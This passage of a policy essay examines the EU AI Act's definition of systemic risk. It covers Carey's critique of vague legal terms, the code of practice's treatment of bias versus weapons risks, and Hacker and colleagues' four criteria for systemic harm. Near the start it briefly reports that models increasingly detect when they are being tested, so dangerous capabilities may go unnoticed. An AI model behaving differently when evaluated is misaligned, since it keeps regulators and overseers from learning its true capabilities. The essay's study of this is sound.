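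Rights and weapons differ less on thresholds than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, so the developers had to make a judgement without a clear result. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities may be missed. A test that uses a pair of ordinary letters from tenants probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than one that stages an attack on a hospital.

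At least 51% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that limits set by a third party would effectively reduce each of the four risks, including discrimination. Most of them evidently thought that a limit could make sense for bias. They did not say where the limit should be, so somebody still has to choose one.

The safety argument still supports setting priorities, because a provider that had to treat every social harm with equal thoroughness might test for all of them superficially. Requiring deeper testing for weapons than for bias, as the code's two routes do, is reasonable. Dropping bias from the list without any test is much less so, since a short automated comparison of letters takes far fewer resources than a study of whether novices can make a pathogen.

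### Carey and the uncertainty in the law

Carey objects to the concept itself, whichever harms it covers. Legislators usually regulate risks when experts can tell them which harms are likely and how serious they would be. Carey argues that this knowledge does not yet exist for general-purpose models, and that the legislators wrote the open question into the law as "systemic risk" and left others to answer it. In doing so, they "institutionalised" the uncertainty they had meant to reduce, making it a permanent part of the legal system.

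Carey sees uncertainty at two levels. At the scientific level, regulators and courts must decide which experts to believe in a field where little is settled. At the regulatory level, the Act measures new models against earlier ones, so its thresholds always follow the technology and companies cannot tell in advance what the law will require. Carey describes such rules with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase "empty formula-like obscurity", meaning words that give the impression of a decision but leave everything open.

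The gap affects rights because developers know most about their models and so will largely decide what counts as a systemic risk. Carey expects them to choose risks they can measure by technical means. Carey's evidence was the third draft of the code, which moved fundamental rights to the optional list. The final code weakens that evidence because it requires providers to consider rights. But it still requires measurable tiers only for the four specified risks, which fits the prediction quite well.

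Carey is less convincing on why developers have worked less on rights. He describes threats to fundamental rights as abstract, diffuse and hard to quantify, which is true of a loss of trust in democracy. But Hofmann and colleagues measured dialect prejudice to a tenth of a percentage point, and loss of control is on the compulsory list even though few people could measure it so precisely. The reason is probably that developers' policies first focused on catastrophes.

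The best objection to Carey's argument is that an open concept lets regulators correct their mistakes without a new law, and one of Carey's own examples supports it. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned catching only the large fish, because this removed the ones most likely to produce large offspring. The rule was precise but wrong. If legislators had listed exact AI risks in 2023, their list might have proved just as wrong.

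Carey partly anticipates this, acknowledging that detailed rules make it hard to adapt and vague ones make it hard to plan. He also accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation. The answer to the objection is that open legal terms usually become clearer with use. Judges, for example, have spent generations working out what "negligence" means in decisions that anyone can read. But providers interpret "systemic risk" in reports to the AI Office that mostly go unpublished. Unless the Office publishes how it interprets the term, outsiders may understand it no better after ten years of practice.

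Karathanasis also worries about this vagueness and assesses the code's categories by five factors, according to Chair AI Regulation. One factor is how much a risk depends on context, which would give a provider a convenient argument for leaving discrimination out.

Carey thinks separating models from systems makes matters worse. A model creates the potential for harm, but the harm happens in a product, which may be subject to almost no duties of its own. The letting tool is an example. Extending the duties to everyone who builds on a model would close this gap, but Carey warns that it could overburden small companies.

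### Four criteria for a systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues want to keep the concept but replace the test. They compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and derived four criteria. The table applies these criteria to three risks. Hacker and colleagues discuss discrimination themselves, while the entries for weapons and inference extend their reasoning.

| Criterion | Biased ranking of tenants | Attack with a biological weapon | Inference of personal facts |
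|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and scope of the harm | Large parts of a protected group | Possibly millions of people | Anyone who has written online |
| Collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms | Stereotypes and segregated neighbourhoods | Overwhelmed hospitals and public panic | People stop speaking freely |
| Harm that may be irreversible | A corrected model does not undo years of exclusion | Deaths | Nobody can make a revealed secret private again |
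| Complexity that makes harm spread unpredictably | Many products repeat and reinforce the bias | Infection crosses borders | Strangers combine facts from several services |

All three risks can meet the criteria, and none of the criteria mentions advanced models or the market. The framework therefore gives rights and safety a common test that neither side designed for its own purposes. It also distinguishes systemic from non-systemic harm within each type of risk. For example, a stalker who uses a model to find one address does grave but not systemic harm, while a service that identifies thousands of anonymous critics of a government could well do systemic harm.

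In their framework, Hacker and colleagues also distinguish risks from a single model, from several models that fail in the same way, from models inside platforms, and from models inside institutions such as courts or banks. The Act's definition handles the second kind particularly badly. Suppose five developers train their models on similar text, and all five give low scores to the same dialect. An applicant rejected by an agency using one of these models will then fare no better at agencies using the others. This resembles a financial crisis in which many banks hold the same bad assets. Under the specificity requirement, however, each developer can point out that its model is no worse than older and weaker ones.

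Hacker and colleagues would solve this by removing the most advanced models from the definition. A separate provision would limit the Article 55 duties to certain models based on, for example, computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size.

This division is sensible and would address the chairs' concern that hundreds of companies might have to follow the code. It helps less with the fear that evaluators have too much to do. Under the framework, even false information and environmental damage can be systemic risks, so the criteria exclude hardly any type of harm. The criteria also do not rank risks, so they would not help a provider with ten systemic risks decide which to examine first.

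The proposal would require amending Article 3(65), which the legislators did not change when they revised the Act in July 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office could use the four criteria to judge how severe a risk to rights is, but the risk would still have to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities".
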